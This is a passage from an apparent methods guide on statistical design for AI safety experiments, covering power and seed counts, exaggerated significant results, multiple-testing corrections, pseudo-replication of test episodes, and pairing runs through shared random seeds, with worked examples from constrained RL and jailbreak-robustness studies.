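A small pilot can make the planned number of runs badly wrong because the number needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, σ. With a five-run pilot, the 95% confidence interval for σ extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the number of runs needed could be between about a third and eight times the planned number. With a 20-run pilot, that range narrows to between 0.6 and 2.1 times the planned number.

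In the same paper, Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds it to its network's weights. The second version's standard deviation was 990 points of return in five pilot runs but 1,454 in ten runs, which more than doubles the variance. They also used the pilot's difference of 1,382 points as the effect to plan for, and a difference from five runs is as unreliable as the standard deviation. It is better to plan for the smallest improvement that would change someone's choice of method, which can be chosen without a pilot.

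Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs to estimate the standard deviation, more than most groups can manage for the main experiment. A group with a smaller pilot can inflate its estimate instead. Multiplying the standard deviation from a five-run pilot by 1.56 gives a value at least as large as the true one in 80% of pilots, but the planned experiment then needs 2.4 times as many runs. Groups can also use published standard deviations from well-replicated baselines, as long as the new method's results do not vary much more than the baseline's.

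### Why small significant results exaggerate

An underpowered experiment can miss real differences, and when it does give a significant result, the estimated difference is usually too large, because only a large estimate can pass the test. Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this a type M (magnitude) error in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014).

In the running example with three runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is 8.2 points. If the sample standard deviations match the true 10 points, an observed difference must be about 23 points to be significant in a t-test, more than twice the true difference of 10 points. A smaller difference can be significant only if the runs happen to vary less than that. About 16% of such experiments give a significant result, and the observed differences in those experiments average 19 points.

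The exaggeration shrinks as power rises. Significant results average about 17 points with five runs per arm, 13 with ten and 11 with 20. The exaggeration is much worse for small effects. If the true difference were 5 points, significant results from three runs per arm would average about 17 points, more than three times the true difference. About 9% of them would favour the wrong method, which Gelman and Carlin call a type S error (S for sign).

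This distorts the literature when groups publish mainly their significant results. It also misleads anyone who uses a published effect to plan a follow-up study. A second group that wants 80% power to detect a published 19-point improvement would plan six runs per arm. Six runs per arm have about 35% power to detect the true 10-point difference, so the replication would probably fail even though B is better.

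The problem is much smaller for huge effects. Nearly any set of three runs would show a significant gap between DACE and MAGIC on the disguised requests, so there is little selection for lucky sets. The risk is greatest for results that barely reach significance with three to five runs.

### Several comparisons and repeated looks

The 5% false positive rate applies to one test. If a researcher compares two equally good methods on all eight CRAX tasks, with separate runs for each task, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate. Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which keeps this rate at or below 5% by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests.

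For eight tests, the threshold becomes 0.00625, and the 16 in the sample size formula becomes 26. A researcher who wants to make a separate claim about each task therefore needs about 60% more runs per task.

The Holm correction gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never detects fewer effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, m. If that p-value is no larger than its threshold, the procedure compares the next with 0.05/(m − 1), then 0.05/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

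For example, Yu and colleagues discuss seven measures in DACE's seed analysis. Welch's test on the reported means and standard deviations gives the following approximate p-values.

| Measure | Approximate p-value | Holm threshold | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN jailbreaks | 0.0007 | 0.0071 | yes |
| WildJailbreak disguised requests | 0.0014 | 0.0083 | yes |
| HarmBench adversarial requests | 0.02 | 0.0100 | no |
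| WildGuardTest adversarial requests | 0.03 | procedure has stopped | no |
| AlpacaEval answer quality | 0.03 | procedure has stopped | no |
| Instruction-following | above 0.5 | procedure has stopped | no |
| Harmless-request compliance | above 0.5 | procedure has stopped | no |

Five of the seven differences are significant when tested individually, and two remain significant after the correction. The three that lose significance may well be real, but three runs per method are too few to establish them when all seven are tested together.

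The same problem arises when researchers compare learning curves at many points in training. Colas and colleagues suggest choosing a rule in advance, such as calling one algorithm better if more than half of 100 comparisons along the curve are significant. Even then, the rule's false positive rate can be up to twice the threshold for each comparison, so they halve that threshold to 0.025.

Adding runs until the result is significant is a less visible form of multiple testing. A researcher might train five models per method, run a test, and train five more of each if the p-value is too high. Each test adds another chance of a false positive. With five equally spaced tests at the 0.05 threshold, the overall false positive rate is about 14%.

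Researchers can validly add runs in stages if their significance thresholds account for the repeated testing. With five planned looks, testing at about 0.016 each time keeps the overall false positive rate near 5%. Timothée Mathieu and colleagues developed AdaStop (2023) to compare several reinforcement learning algorithms this way. It trains a batch of runs for each algorithm and applies a permutation test, which compares the observed differences with those that arise when the runs are randomly reassigned to algorithms. It stops testing a pair once their comparison is decided, and adds another batch only for algorithms with undecided comparisons, up to a maximum set in advance. Its thresholds limit the chance of any false positive across all pairs and stages.

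Staged testing suits safety research because nobody knows beforehand whether a new method's effect will be about 11 standard deviations, like DACE's, or about 1, like the running example's. If the difference is large, researchers can stop after a batch or two and use the saved compute for comparisons between methods whose effects are closer.

### The probability that one run beats another

With enough runs, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore propose a criterion that also depends on the size of the difference. It uses P(A > B), the probability that a single run of method A scores better than a single run of method B, which is 0.5 when the methods are equal.

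To estimate the probability that A beats B, they train both methods k times, match the runs in pairs, and compute the share of pairs that A wins, with a bootstrap confidence interval. They call A better if the interval's lower end is above 0.5 (a significant result) and its upper end is above 0.75 (a meaningful one). The second condition requires only that the data be consistent with a probability above 0.75, so the estimate itself can be lower.

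If the results of both methods are normally distributed with equal spread, P(A > B) equals Φ(d/√2), where d is the standardised effect and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to an effect of 0.95. In the running example, the better method does better 76% of the time, just over the 0.75 threshold. A company that will train only one model may find this probability more useful than a difference in means.

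Bouthillier and colleagues tested the criterion in simulations built from their five supervised-learning tasks, with 50 runs per method.

| Rule for calling A better | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each, A ahead by a fixed margin | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, A ahead by the same margin | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, threshold 0.75 | about 5% | about 30% |

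The fixed margin was two standard deviations, chosen to match the average improvement in published results. Averaging 50 runs gives a precise estimate, but it missed so much because the rule excludes any real improvement smaller than that margin. A t-test has no such margin, and with 50 runs per arm it would detect an effect of one standard deviation almost every time. The simulations are evidence against using this kind of fixed margin, but they do not show that the new criterion beats a t-test.

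The criterion also doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. Detecting a probability of 0.75 with 80% power takes roughly 20 runs per arm with a rank test, about the same as a t-test needs for the equivalent effect. With very few runs, the criterion is unreliable. If A wins all three pairs, every bootstrap resample contains only wins, so the interval is the single value 1 and A passes both conditions. But if the two methods are equally good, one of them will still win all three pairs a quarter of the time.

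## Why more episodes cannot replace more seeds

The run counts in the previous section assume that a researcher knows each trained policy's true violation rate. In practice, the researcher estimates this rate from a limited number of test episodes, which adds noise. Testing usually takes far fewer resources than training, so a researcher with only three training runs may try to compensate by testing each policy thousands of times. More episodes reduce the noise from testing, but the sample still contains only three policies.

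### Two sources of variance

Suppose an arm has n runs, and each trained policy goes through m episodes. The measured score of one run is the method's average θ, plus the amount by which that run's true score differs from θ, plus the average luck of its m episodes. The true scores have variance σ_b² across runs, the between-run variance. Single episodes of one policy have variance σ_w², the within-run variance, so the average of m episodes adds σ_w²/m. Averaging n independent runs divides the total by n:

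variance of the arm's mean = (σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / n

More episodes shrink only the second term in the brackets, while more runs shrink both.

In the running example, method A violates the safety limit in 30% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across runs, so σ_b² is 0.01. An episode scores 1 if it violates the limit and 0 otherwise. For a policy with true violation rate p, the variance of that score is p(1 − p), which averages 0.30 − (0.30² + 0.10²) = 0.20 over A's policies. The last column of the table shows how many runs per arm give 80% power to detect B's ten-point improvement, using the sample size formula from the previous section and including testing noise.

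| Episodes per run | Standard deviation of a run's measured rate | Standard error of A's mean, three runs | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.3 points | 10.0 points | 44 |
| 50 | 11.8 points | 6.8 points | 22 |
| 200 | 10.5 points | 6.1 points | 18 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 points | 5.8 points | 16 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 points | 5.8 points | 16 |

Adding episodes helps a lot when each run has very few. With 10 episodes per run, the experiment needs almost three times as many runs as it would with perfect measurement. But going from 50 to 1,000 episodes on each of three runs takes 2,850 more episodes and lowers the standard error only from 6.8 to 5.8 points. Training two more policies instead, and testing each on 50 episodes, would lower it to 5.3 points, which no number of episodes could achieve with the original three runs.

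### Counting episodes as if they were runs

Three runs of 50 episodes produce 150 results. Putting all 150 into the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives √(0.3 × 0.7/150), or 3.7 points, but the correct figure is 6.8 points.

Treating episodes from the same training run as independent results is a mistake that statisticians call pseudo-replication. The usual formula assumes each result is an independent draw, but all 50 episodes of a run come from the same policy. If training happened to produce an unusually reckless policy, all 50 results reflect it.

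The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the correlation between two episodes from the same run, and it equals the between-run share of the total variance:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

For method A, this is 0.01/0.21, or 0.048. Such a small correlation looks harmless, but every episode shares it with 49 others. The *design effect* is the factor by which the grouping multiplies the variance of the mean:

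design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With 50 episodes per run, the design effect is 3.3, so the correct standard error is √3.3 ≈ 1.8 times the naive one.

Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent episodes, each from a different policy. The 150 episodes are equivalent to 45 independent ones. With 1,000 episodes per run, the 3,000 episodes are equivalent to 62. Even with unlimited testing, three runs of method A cannot exceed the equivalent of 63.

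Pseudo-replication also produces false positives, and running more episodes makes them more common. Suppose two methods are equally safe and both vary as method A does. With three runs per method and 50 episodes per run, a test that pools the episodes will show a significant difference about 28% of the time. With 1,000 episodes per run, it will do so about 78% of the time, because the standard error calculated from pooled episodes keeps shrinking while the true standard error hardly changes.

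The same arithmetic applies to any results that come in groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of grouping on DROP, a reading test in which a language model answers several questions about each passage. The standard error was 1.34 points when Miller allowed for the grouping and 0.44 when he did not. On RACE-H, another reading test, allowing for the grouping made the standard error only 10% larger, so the size of the correction has to be estimated from the data.

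### One driving method, two analyses

In *Seeing Before Colliding* (June 2026), Tetteh and Fleming reported a safer way to train driving policies, with confidence intervals computed from episodes. They reported on the method again in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (September 2026), this time computing the intervals from training seeds, and most of their conclusions changed.

The method uses CLIP, an existing model that scores how well an image matches a description. During training, CLIP compares images of the simulated road with phrases describing safe driving and phrases such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". A match with the safe phrases adds a bonus to the reward, while a match with the dangerous ones was meant to raise the penalty on unsafe behaviour before a collision. The comparison arm is PPO-Lagrangian, the same algorithm without CLIP.

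Both papers include tests in MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, on easy, medium and hard settings. The main safety measure is the share of episodes that end in a catastrophe, defined as a cost above 100, which is four times the allowed limit.

In June, Tetteh and Fleming used three training seeds per method on the easy setting and five on each of the others, and tested every policy on 20 episodes. On the medium setting, catastrophes fell from 41% to 26% (95% interval for the change: −26 to −5 points). They presented this drop as their strongest evidence that the method works outside the racing simulator used for their main experiments.

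The original analysis bootstrapped over episodes, which treats each method's 100 episodes as 100 independent pieces of evidence. But each method had only five policies, whose catastrophe rates ranged from 15% to 60% for PPO-Lagrangian and from 15% to 40% for the CLIP method. Welch's t-test on these ten rates gives an interval of about −40 to +10 points for the difference between methods, with a p-value of 0.20. Running more episodes would not have settled the matter, because even unlimited episodes with the same ten policies would have lowered the standard error of the difference only from about 10.5 points to about 8.

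For the September paper, Tetteh and Fleming used ten seeds per method on the hard setting and kept three and five on the other two settings. They tested each policy on 50 episodes and bootstrapped over seeds, so each resample included or left out whole runs.

| Setting | June: catastrophe rate without and with CLIP | June: 95% interval for the change | September: catastrophe rate without and with CLIP | September: 95% interval for the change |
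|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% and 35% | includes zero | 14.0% and 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 41% and 26% | −26 to −5 | 26.0% and 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 33% and 31% | includes zero | 31.6% and 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |

The September results no longer showed an improvement on the medium setting, but they did show one on the hard setting, where the June results had shown almost no difference. The new kind of interval cannot explain this by itself, because it does not change the catastrophe rates. The September figures come from different trained policies and a different test procedure, which corrected faults in the simulator's seeding. But with only a handful of runs in each arm, one would expect rates to move this much between two experiments.

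The evidence is strongest in the hard setting. Welch's test on the ten rates per method gives an interval of −23 to −2 points, close to the bootstrap interval. Pooling the 500 episodes per method would have given −18 to −7, which is about half as wide and greatly overstates the precision.

The harm on the easy setting is less certain than its interval suggests, because a bootstrap over three seeds usually gives intervals that are too narrow. Welch's test gives an interval of roughly −16 to +53 points, which includes zero. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that an exact test on so few seeds could not have found the difference significant.

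A second set of policies accidentally replicated the first. It was meant to test a different setting of the CLIP bonus, but the new setting never took effect in MetaDrive. The catastrophe rates of the two sets still differed by 7.5 points on easy difficulty, 6.8 on medium and 8.2 on hard, even though the method was the same.

On the hard setting, the five replication runs had a catastrophe rate of 27.6%, only 4 points below PPO-Lagrangian. Tetteh and Fleming used these runs only to gauge how much results vary, and concluded that the direction of the improvement was detectable but its size was imprecise. Adding the five runs to the original ten shrinks the estimated improvement from 12.2 to 9.5 points. If all 15 runs are treated as independent, Welch's test gives an interval of about −21 to +2 points for the difference in catastrophe rate, which includes zero. The method may well help on the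 hard setting, but these runs are not enough to establish that it does.

Some of the improvement may also come from policies that barely drove, since a car that stays still rarely crashes. On the hard setting, 28.6% of the CLIP method's episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian, and most of these episodes came from two of the ten training runs. More episodes with those two policies would confirm that they are passive, but finding out how often the method produces such policies would require more training runs.

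The explanation for the method's success changed as well. In June, Tetteh and Fleming argued that CLIP gave early warning of collisions, citing a single episode in the racing simulator in which its danger score rose several steps before the crash. In September, they checked 360 episodes in that simulator and found that the score was, on average, lower before a collision than at other times. They also recalculated the penalty on unsafe behaviour without CLIP's contribution, and the penalty hardly changed.

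Another June claim was that only CLIP kept a substantial reward in the hardest race while staying within the cost limit. That reward, 31.8, included CLIP's bonus. The September tests counted only the driving reward, which was 0.06, and no policy tested for progress finished the first stage of the course.

### How many episodes to run per policy

Given a fixed budget, the best number of episodes depends on what training and testing cost. Let C_r be the cost of training one policy and C_e the cost of one test episode. An arm with n runs then costs n(C_r + mC_e). For a total budget T, the researcher can afford n = T/(C_r + mC_e) runs, and the variance of the arm's mean is

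(σ_b² + σ_w²/m) × (C_r + mC_e) / T

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on m. One is mσ_b²C_e, which grows with m because money spent on episodes is not available for runs. The other is σ_w²C_r/m, which falls as the measurements become more precise. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

m = √[(C_r × σ_w²) / (C_e × σ_b²)]

PPO-Lagrangian on MetaDrive's hard setting provides realistic numbers. Training takes a million simulator steps and an episode takes at most 1,000, so if testing runs at the same speed as training, one training run takes as long as 1,000 full-length test episodes. The ten measured catastrophe rates have a standard deviation of 12.9 points. Subtracting the noise from testing each policy on only 50 episodes leaves a standard deviation of about 11.2 points between runs, or a σ_b² of 0.0125. The within-run variance σ_w² is about 0.205. These estimates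 treat the episodes as independent draws, although every policy faced the same 50 scenarios.

The best number of episodes is then √(1,000 × 0.205/0.0125), or about 130. The next table shows how precisely one could measure an arm's mean with the same budget as ten runs of 50 episodes each.

| Episodes per run | Runs the budget allows | Standard error of the arm's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4 | 5.6 points |
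| 50 | 10.0 | 4.1 points |
| 130 | 9.3 | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 4.9 points |
| 5,000 | 1.8 | 8.5 points |

Anything between 50 and 300 episodes per policy gives a standard error within about 5% of the lowest possible. Testing each policy 1,000 times uses half the budget and gives a less precise result than testing it 50 times.

The best number of episodes, m, grows only with the square root of the cost ratio. If training were 100 times more expensive relative to testing, the best m would be ten times larger, or about 1,300. The formula does not account for the larger multiplier used in a t-test when there are few runs. When the budget allows only a few runs, it is better to choose an m somewhat below the formula's value and train another policy.

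The formula can also favour more test episodes over more training runs when runs hardly differ. Tetteh and Fleming trained six policies per method on a task from Bullet Safety-Gym, in which a simulated car must reach a goal without touching hazards, and tested each policy on 200 episodes. The catastrophe rates of the six PPO-Lagrangian policies ranged from 11% to 16%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. If all six had been equally safe, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 2.4 points over 200 episodes each, so these runs give no sign of between-run variance.

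On a task where runs differ little beyond episode noise, more episodes are nearly as good as more runs. In June, with six policies per method and 20 episodes per policy, the interval for the difference between methods was 12.5 points wide. With 200 episodes per policy, it was 5.0 points wide, although the second interval came from the more cautious bootstrap over seeds. A researcher can check whether a task is of this kind by comparing the spread of the runs' scores with the spread that episode noise alone would produce, √(σ_w²/m). If the two are about equal, the next step is to test the existing policies on more episodes. With only three runs, though, the spread of scores may be small by chance.

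### Sampling more answers from one language model

Sampling another answer from a language model takes very little compute compared with fine-tuning it again, so safety fine-tuning experiments often have thousands of episodes but only one training run. A researcher with one run might sample several complete sets of answers from the trained model and report the standard deviation between the sets, but this reflects only within-run variance.

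Chang and colleagues collected about 64,000 answers from each model in their jailbreak experiment. A fresh set of 64,000 answers from the same model would typically change its refusal rate by no more than about 0.2 percentage points, while a new safety-training seed changed it by 2 points. Error bars from resampled answers would therefore have been far too narrow for a claim about the training method.

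Tests that treat each prompt as a separate observation have the same limitation. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tries to make language models more helpful on sensitive questions without making them less safe. A model rewrites a sensitive prompt to bring out a legitimate need behind it, then revises its original answer to meet that need. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the revised answers with LoRA.

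Manoranjan and colleagues report significance tests across prompts for the fine-tuned models, and nearly all the p-values are below 0.001. These tests account for variation between prompts, but not between training seeds.

The rewriting procedure can also be used without fine-tuning, in which case there is no training seed to vary. For this version, Manoranjan and colleagues split the prompts into three equal parts and ran a paired t-test across them. This is a reasonable choice because each claim concerns one existing model with fixed weights, although readers of a results table could easily mistake the three parts for three training runs.

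Testing whether the procedure helps language models in general requires a different calculation, in which each model counts as one observation. Manoranjan and colleagues tested seven models on the 939 sensitive prompts in Do-Not-Answer. A judge model compared the revised answers with the originals, and each model's score was the percentage of wins for the revised answers minus the percentage of losses. Scores ranged from +66 points for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to −32 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which mostly failed to use the rewritten prompts. All seven differences were significant at the 0.01 level when tested separately. The average score is +28 points, and a t-interval that treats the seven models as a random sample runs from −1 to +57. More prompts would hardly narrow that interval, because nearly all of its width comes from the differences between models.

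## Giving both methods the same random seeds

When every run has its own seed, the difference between two methods' averages includes random variation from both methods' seeds. In a *paired design*, a researcher trains both methods with each seed and analyses the difference within each pair. If a seed that worsens one method's score also worsens the other's, some of that effect cancels in the subtraction. The amount that cancels depends on the *seed-level correlation*, ρ, the correlation between the two methods' scores across the shared seeds.

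### Common random numbers

The idea comes from operations research, where analysts simulate factories, warehouses and queues to choose between designs. If one simulated checkout gets a busy day and the other a quiet one, the comparison is unfair. With *common random numbers*, the analyst feeds both simulations the same random draws, so the same customers arrive at the same times in each. Kelton points out in *Some Modest Proposals for Simulation Software* that this is a form of blocking. An agronomist does the same by planting two varieties of wheat in every field, so that good or bad soil affects both.

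Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, worked out when the method is certain to help. The main condition is that both systems respond to the random inputs in the same direction. For example, if longer service times lengthen the wait under both designs, sharing the service times cannot produce a negative correlation between the results. It also helps if small changes in the inputs make only small changes in the results. For systems that do not strictly meet these conditions, they advise looking at what happens when events change order. But *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports experiments on an inventory model in which shared numbers produced a negative correlation and made the comparison less precise.

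The same approach works for testing trained policies. A programmer can write any simulated environment so that chance enters only through a list of random numbers drawn in advance. A policy that acts deterministically then gets the same score every time it is tested on a given list. Two policies tested on the same list face the same hazards in the same places. A layout with hazards crowded around the goal will worsen the scores of most policies, so the two scores should tend to rise and fall together.

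Sharing seeds is less certain to correlate the two methods' results when the seeds control training. Initial weights that suit one method may not suit the other, so one set is not simply harder than another in the way a layout can be. Researchers therefore have to measure ρ for whole training runs, because they cannot determine its size from theory.

### The variance of a paired difference

Let A(s) and B(s) be the scores of the two methods when trained with seed s. The variance of A(s) − B(s) is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is ρσ_Aσ_B. Averaging over n independent seeds divides this by n:

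variance of the mean difference = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / n

With separate seeds, the covariance is zero and the last term disappears. The expected difference is the same in both designs, so pairing changes only the precision of the estimate.

The next table gives invented results for five shared seeds, with violation rates in percent. The averages match the running example.

| Seed | Method A | Method B | Difference |
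|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| 5 | 42 | 28 | 14 |
| Mean | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 9.5 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

An unpaired t-test on these ten rates gives a p-value of 0.13, while a paired t-test on the five differences gives 0.005. The two methods' rates have a correlation of 0.91 across seeds, so taking differences cancels most of the variation between seeds, and the differences vary less than half as much as the rates.

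If both methods have the same standard deviation σ, the variance of the mean difference simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. Getting the same variance with separate seeds would take n/(1 − ρ) runs per arm. A correlation of 0.5 doubles the effective number of runs, and 0.8 multiplies it by five.

The required sample size shrinks by the same factor, to about 16(1 − ρ)/(Δ/σ)² pairs for 80% power. In the running example, where Δ/σ = 1, that gives 8 pairs for ρ = 0.5 and 4 for ρ = 0.8. Using the t-distribution raises these figures to 10 and 6.

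| Design | Needed for an effect of 1 | Needed for an effect of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate seeds | 17 runs per arm | 64 runs per arm |
| Shared seeds, ρ = 0 | 18 pairs | 65 pairs |
| Shared seeds, ρ = 0.2 | 15 pairs | 53 pairs |
| Shared seeds, ρ = 0.5 | 10 pairs | 34 pairs |
| Shared seeds, ρ = 0.8 | 6 pairs | 15 pairs |
| Shared seeds, ρ = 0.9 | 4 pairs | 9 pairs |

In total, the researcher trains 20 policies if ρ is 0.5 and 12 if it is 0.8, instead of 34. For a group limited to five runs per method, sharing seeds raises power from 29% to 40% if ρ is 0.5 and to about 75% if it is 0.8.

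The gain is smaller when one method's results vary more than the other's. In general, pairing multiplies the effective number of runs by

(σ_A² + σ_B²) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

If A has a standard deviation of 10 points and B of 20, a correlation of 0.8 multiplies the effective number of runs by 2.8 instead of 5. Even a perfect correlation would leave some noise in the difference, because each seed would move B's score twice as far from its average as A's.

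### What two runs can share

A training seed controls several kinds of randomness, and some are easier to share than others.

*Initial weights.* Two methods that train the same network can start from identical weights. If the networks differ in size or structure, there is no natural way to match their weights. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing anyway because it does no harm, though it would help little in that case. In safety fine-tuning, both methods usually start from the same base model, and only a small part of the initial weights is random. With LoRA, that part is the starting values of the added matrices.

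Both runs can use the training examples in the same order. If one method adds prompts, the researcher can shuffle the shared prompts identically for both runs and place the added ones with a separate random draw.

In a task like those in CRAX, where a robot drives around hazards, both policies can train on the same sequence of hazard and goal positions. The policies will still collect different data because they drive differently.

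On many robot tasks, a policy in training picks an action by computing a preferred value and adding a random amount, called exploration noise. Both runs can use the same underlying random numbers for this noise. Sharing them probably matters less as training goes on, because the same noise has different effects once the two robots are in different places.

*Evaluation episodes.* The researcher can test both trained policies on the same layouts. This removes some within-run noise, which would otherwise lower the measured correlation produced by sharing the training seed. Suppose the true violation rates in the running example have a correlation of 0.8. If the researcher tests each policy on its own random layouts, the correlation between the measured rates falls to about 0.6 with 50 episodes per policy, and to about 0.3 with 10.

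All of these draws should be the same within a pair and different between pairs. If every pair used the same 50 test layouts, the result would depend on those layouts, and training more pairs would not show by how much. For example, for ten runs per method on a fixed dataset, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend drawing ten random splits into training and test data and giving each split to both methods. The experiment then covers many circumstances, and neither method gets easier ones.

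### Keeping the random numbers in step

Setting the same seed at the start of both programs is usually not enough. A random number generator produces one long sequence, and each part of the program takes the next number from it. Constrained reinforcement learning methods often train an extra network to predict future cost. Setting that network's initial weights uses thousands of random numbers, so hazard positions and other later draws no longer match those in the simpler method's run.

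Common random numbers therefore require *synchronisation*, which means that each random draw serves the same purpose in both systems. Kelton describes this as critical but usually overlooked. Simulation software of the time reused the same seed by default, so users got common random numbers automatically, but the draws were rarely synchronised. Kelton recommends using a separate stream of random numbers for each source of randomness and dividing each stream into substreams, so that the systems line up again at the start of every repetition.

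Synchronisation can also fail when a program draws an unpredictable quantity of random numbers for one task. For example, a layout generator might place hazards at random and try again whenever two overlap, so one layout might take 12 draws and another 40. Glasserman and Yao note the same problem with any sampling method that rejects some of its draws. They recommend either methods that use a fixed quantity of random numbers or a separate block of numbers for each task.

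For a comparison of two training methods, the procedure could be as follows.

1. Draw one master seed for each pair of runs.
2. Combine the master seed with a label for each purpose, such as "initial weights", "data order", "layouts", "exploration" and "evaluation", to start a separate generator for each.
3. For layouts, add the episode number as well, so that episode 500 has the same layout in both runs even if earlier episodes took different numbers of draws.
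4. Give any component that only one method has its own generator.
5. Before the full experiment, check that the initial weights, the first batches of data and the first layouts are identical in both arms.
6. Run one method twice with the same master seed. Any difference between the two results comes from randomness that the seeds do not control.

The last check matters because seeds do not control everything. Bouthillier and colleagues ran each of five seeds five times for every source of randomness, and interrupted and resumed training to see whether the results changed. These checks exposed many bugs. The researchers also found that the same seeds gave different results on different models of graphics processor and with different versions of PyTorch, the software library they used. Both runs of a pair should therefore use the same hardware and software. On one of their five tasks, image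 segmentation, they could not make the results exactly repeatable.

### Measured correlations in a simulated economy

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured seed-level correlations between two versions of a trained system. The experiment used TaxAI, a simulated economy in which 100 households learn how much to work and save while a government learns to set taxes. In one version, the government also learned what share of national output to spend on a basic income for every household. Both versions used the same learning algorithm, settings and length of training.

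Sharma trained both versions with the same 22 seeds under each of three government objectives: raising output (GDP), reducing inequality, or a mixture of the two. Sharma measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all households have the same amount and 1 when one household has everything. The table shows the correlations and the estimated effect of basic income on wealth inequality.

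| Government's objective | ρ for GDP per person | ρ for wealth Gini | Change in wealth Gini | Paired 95% interval | Interval ignoring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.92 | 0.68 | −0.024 | −0.054 to +0.006 | −0.075 to +0.027 |
| Mixture | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to +0.018 |
| Less inequality | 0.95 | 0.91 | −0.034 | −0.049 to −0.019 | −0.081 to +0.013 |

Under two of the three objectives, basic income clearly reduced wealth inequality in the paired analysis, but the intervals that ignore the pairing include zero. For the mixed objective, the paired interval is less than a quarter as wide as the unpaired one. Getting an interval that narrow from separate seeds would take roughly 20 times as many runs.

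The other results are weaker. Sharma reports 12 comparisons in total, covering four outcomes under three objectives. Four of the paired intervals exclude zero, one only barely, and probably only the two wealth results above would survive a Bonferroni correction. Sharma also describes a fall in income inequality when the government's objective was to reduce inequality, but the paper's estimate for that case is a change of +0.002, with an interval from −0.021 to +0.026.

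Sharma attributes the high correlations to training settling into one of a few distinct tax regimes. In this explanation, the seed determines the regime, and adding basic income only adjusts the policy within it. In support, Sharma reports that the typical gap in GDP per person between two runs with the same seed was only 6% to 15% of the variation across seeds. For wealth inequality, it was 53% to 67%. These gaps are consistent with the explanation but are not separate evidence for it, because they come from the same outcomes as the correlations, and high correlations would produce small gaps whatever the cause.

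A researcher planning a safety experiment should not assume correlations this high, because they come from one simulator and the two versions differ only by one extra action available to the government. Two safety methods may use different loss functions, data or additional networks, so their runs could diverge much sooner. Sharma acknowledges that wider applicability is an open question.

The intervals labelled "independent" in the paper come from the same paired runs, with the pairing ignored in the calculation, not from a second experiment with separate seeds. The comparison illustrates the variance formula with real correlations, but it does not test whether two separate experiments would have reached different conclusions.

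Even with 22 seeds, the correlations are uncertain. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.68 runs from 0.36 to 0.86. If training settles into a few regimes, the scores form clusters, and that interval is only a rough guide.

Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment gives indirect evidence for language models, since the base model accounted for about 63% of the variance among models trained on the same text. If a researcher applied two safety methods to each of several base models, and the choice of base model affected both methods equally, sharing the base model would produce a correlation of about 0.63 between their results, even with different seeds for the safety training. This estimate is optimistic, because a weakness in the base model that defeats one method might not defeat the other.

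When all the runs start from one base model, its influence is constant and adds nothing to ρ. The correlation then depends on how similarly the same initial values and data order affect the two methods. Chang and colleagues did not measure this, because all their models received the same kind of safety training. They did find that repeating a pretraining run with its original seed reproduced little of its particular pattern of weaknesses, so sharing a seed over very long training may achieve little.

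### Whether to treat runs as paired

Researchers give conflicting advice on pairing. Colas and colleagues, in their guide to comparing reinforcement learning algorithms, state that the scores of two algorithms are not paired, and they evaluate only tests for unpaired data. Bouthillier and colleagues call pairing optional but highly recommended. Patterson and colleagues also recommend it, along with using separate seeds for the learning system and its environment.

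The conflict is partly because the papers discuss different experiments. Colas and colleagues assume that every run has a different seed, and an unpaired test is correct for such data. The other two groups advise on designing experiments that have not yet begun. They are right that sharing seeds can make a comparison more precise, but neither gives measured correlations for reinforcement learning to show how much. Bouthillier and colleagues also overstate the benefit in one formula, which gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B instead of √(σ_A² + σ_B²). If each method has a standard deviation of 10 points, the correct value is about 14 points, not 20.

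Some experiments are paired by accident. *Comparing System Configurations*, a chapter on simulation software, warns that two simulated samples will be dependent unless the analyst prevents it, because programs reuse the same streams of random numbers. Training every method with seeds 0 to 4 may also produce dependent results. An unpaired test on those runs will be too conservative and miss real differences if the correlation is positive, and will produce too many false positives if it is negative.

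How much pairing helps therefore depends on ρ for the particular methods and measure. In Sharma's simulation, the same runs had a correlation of 0.92 for GDP per person and 0.68 for wealth inequality. In safety experiments, cost and reward will probably also have different correlations, as will attack success and refusals of harmless prompts.

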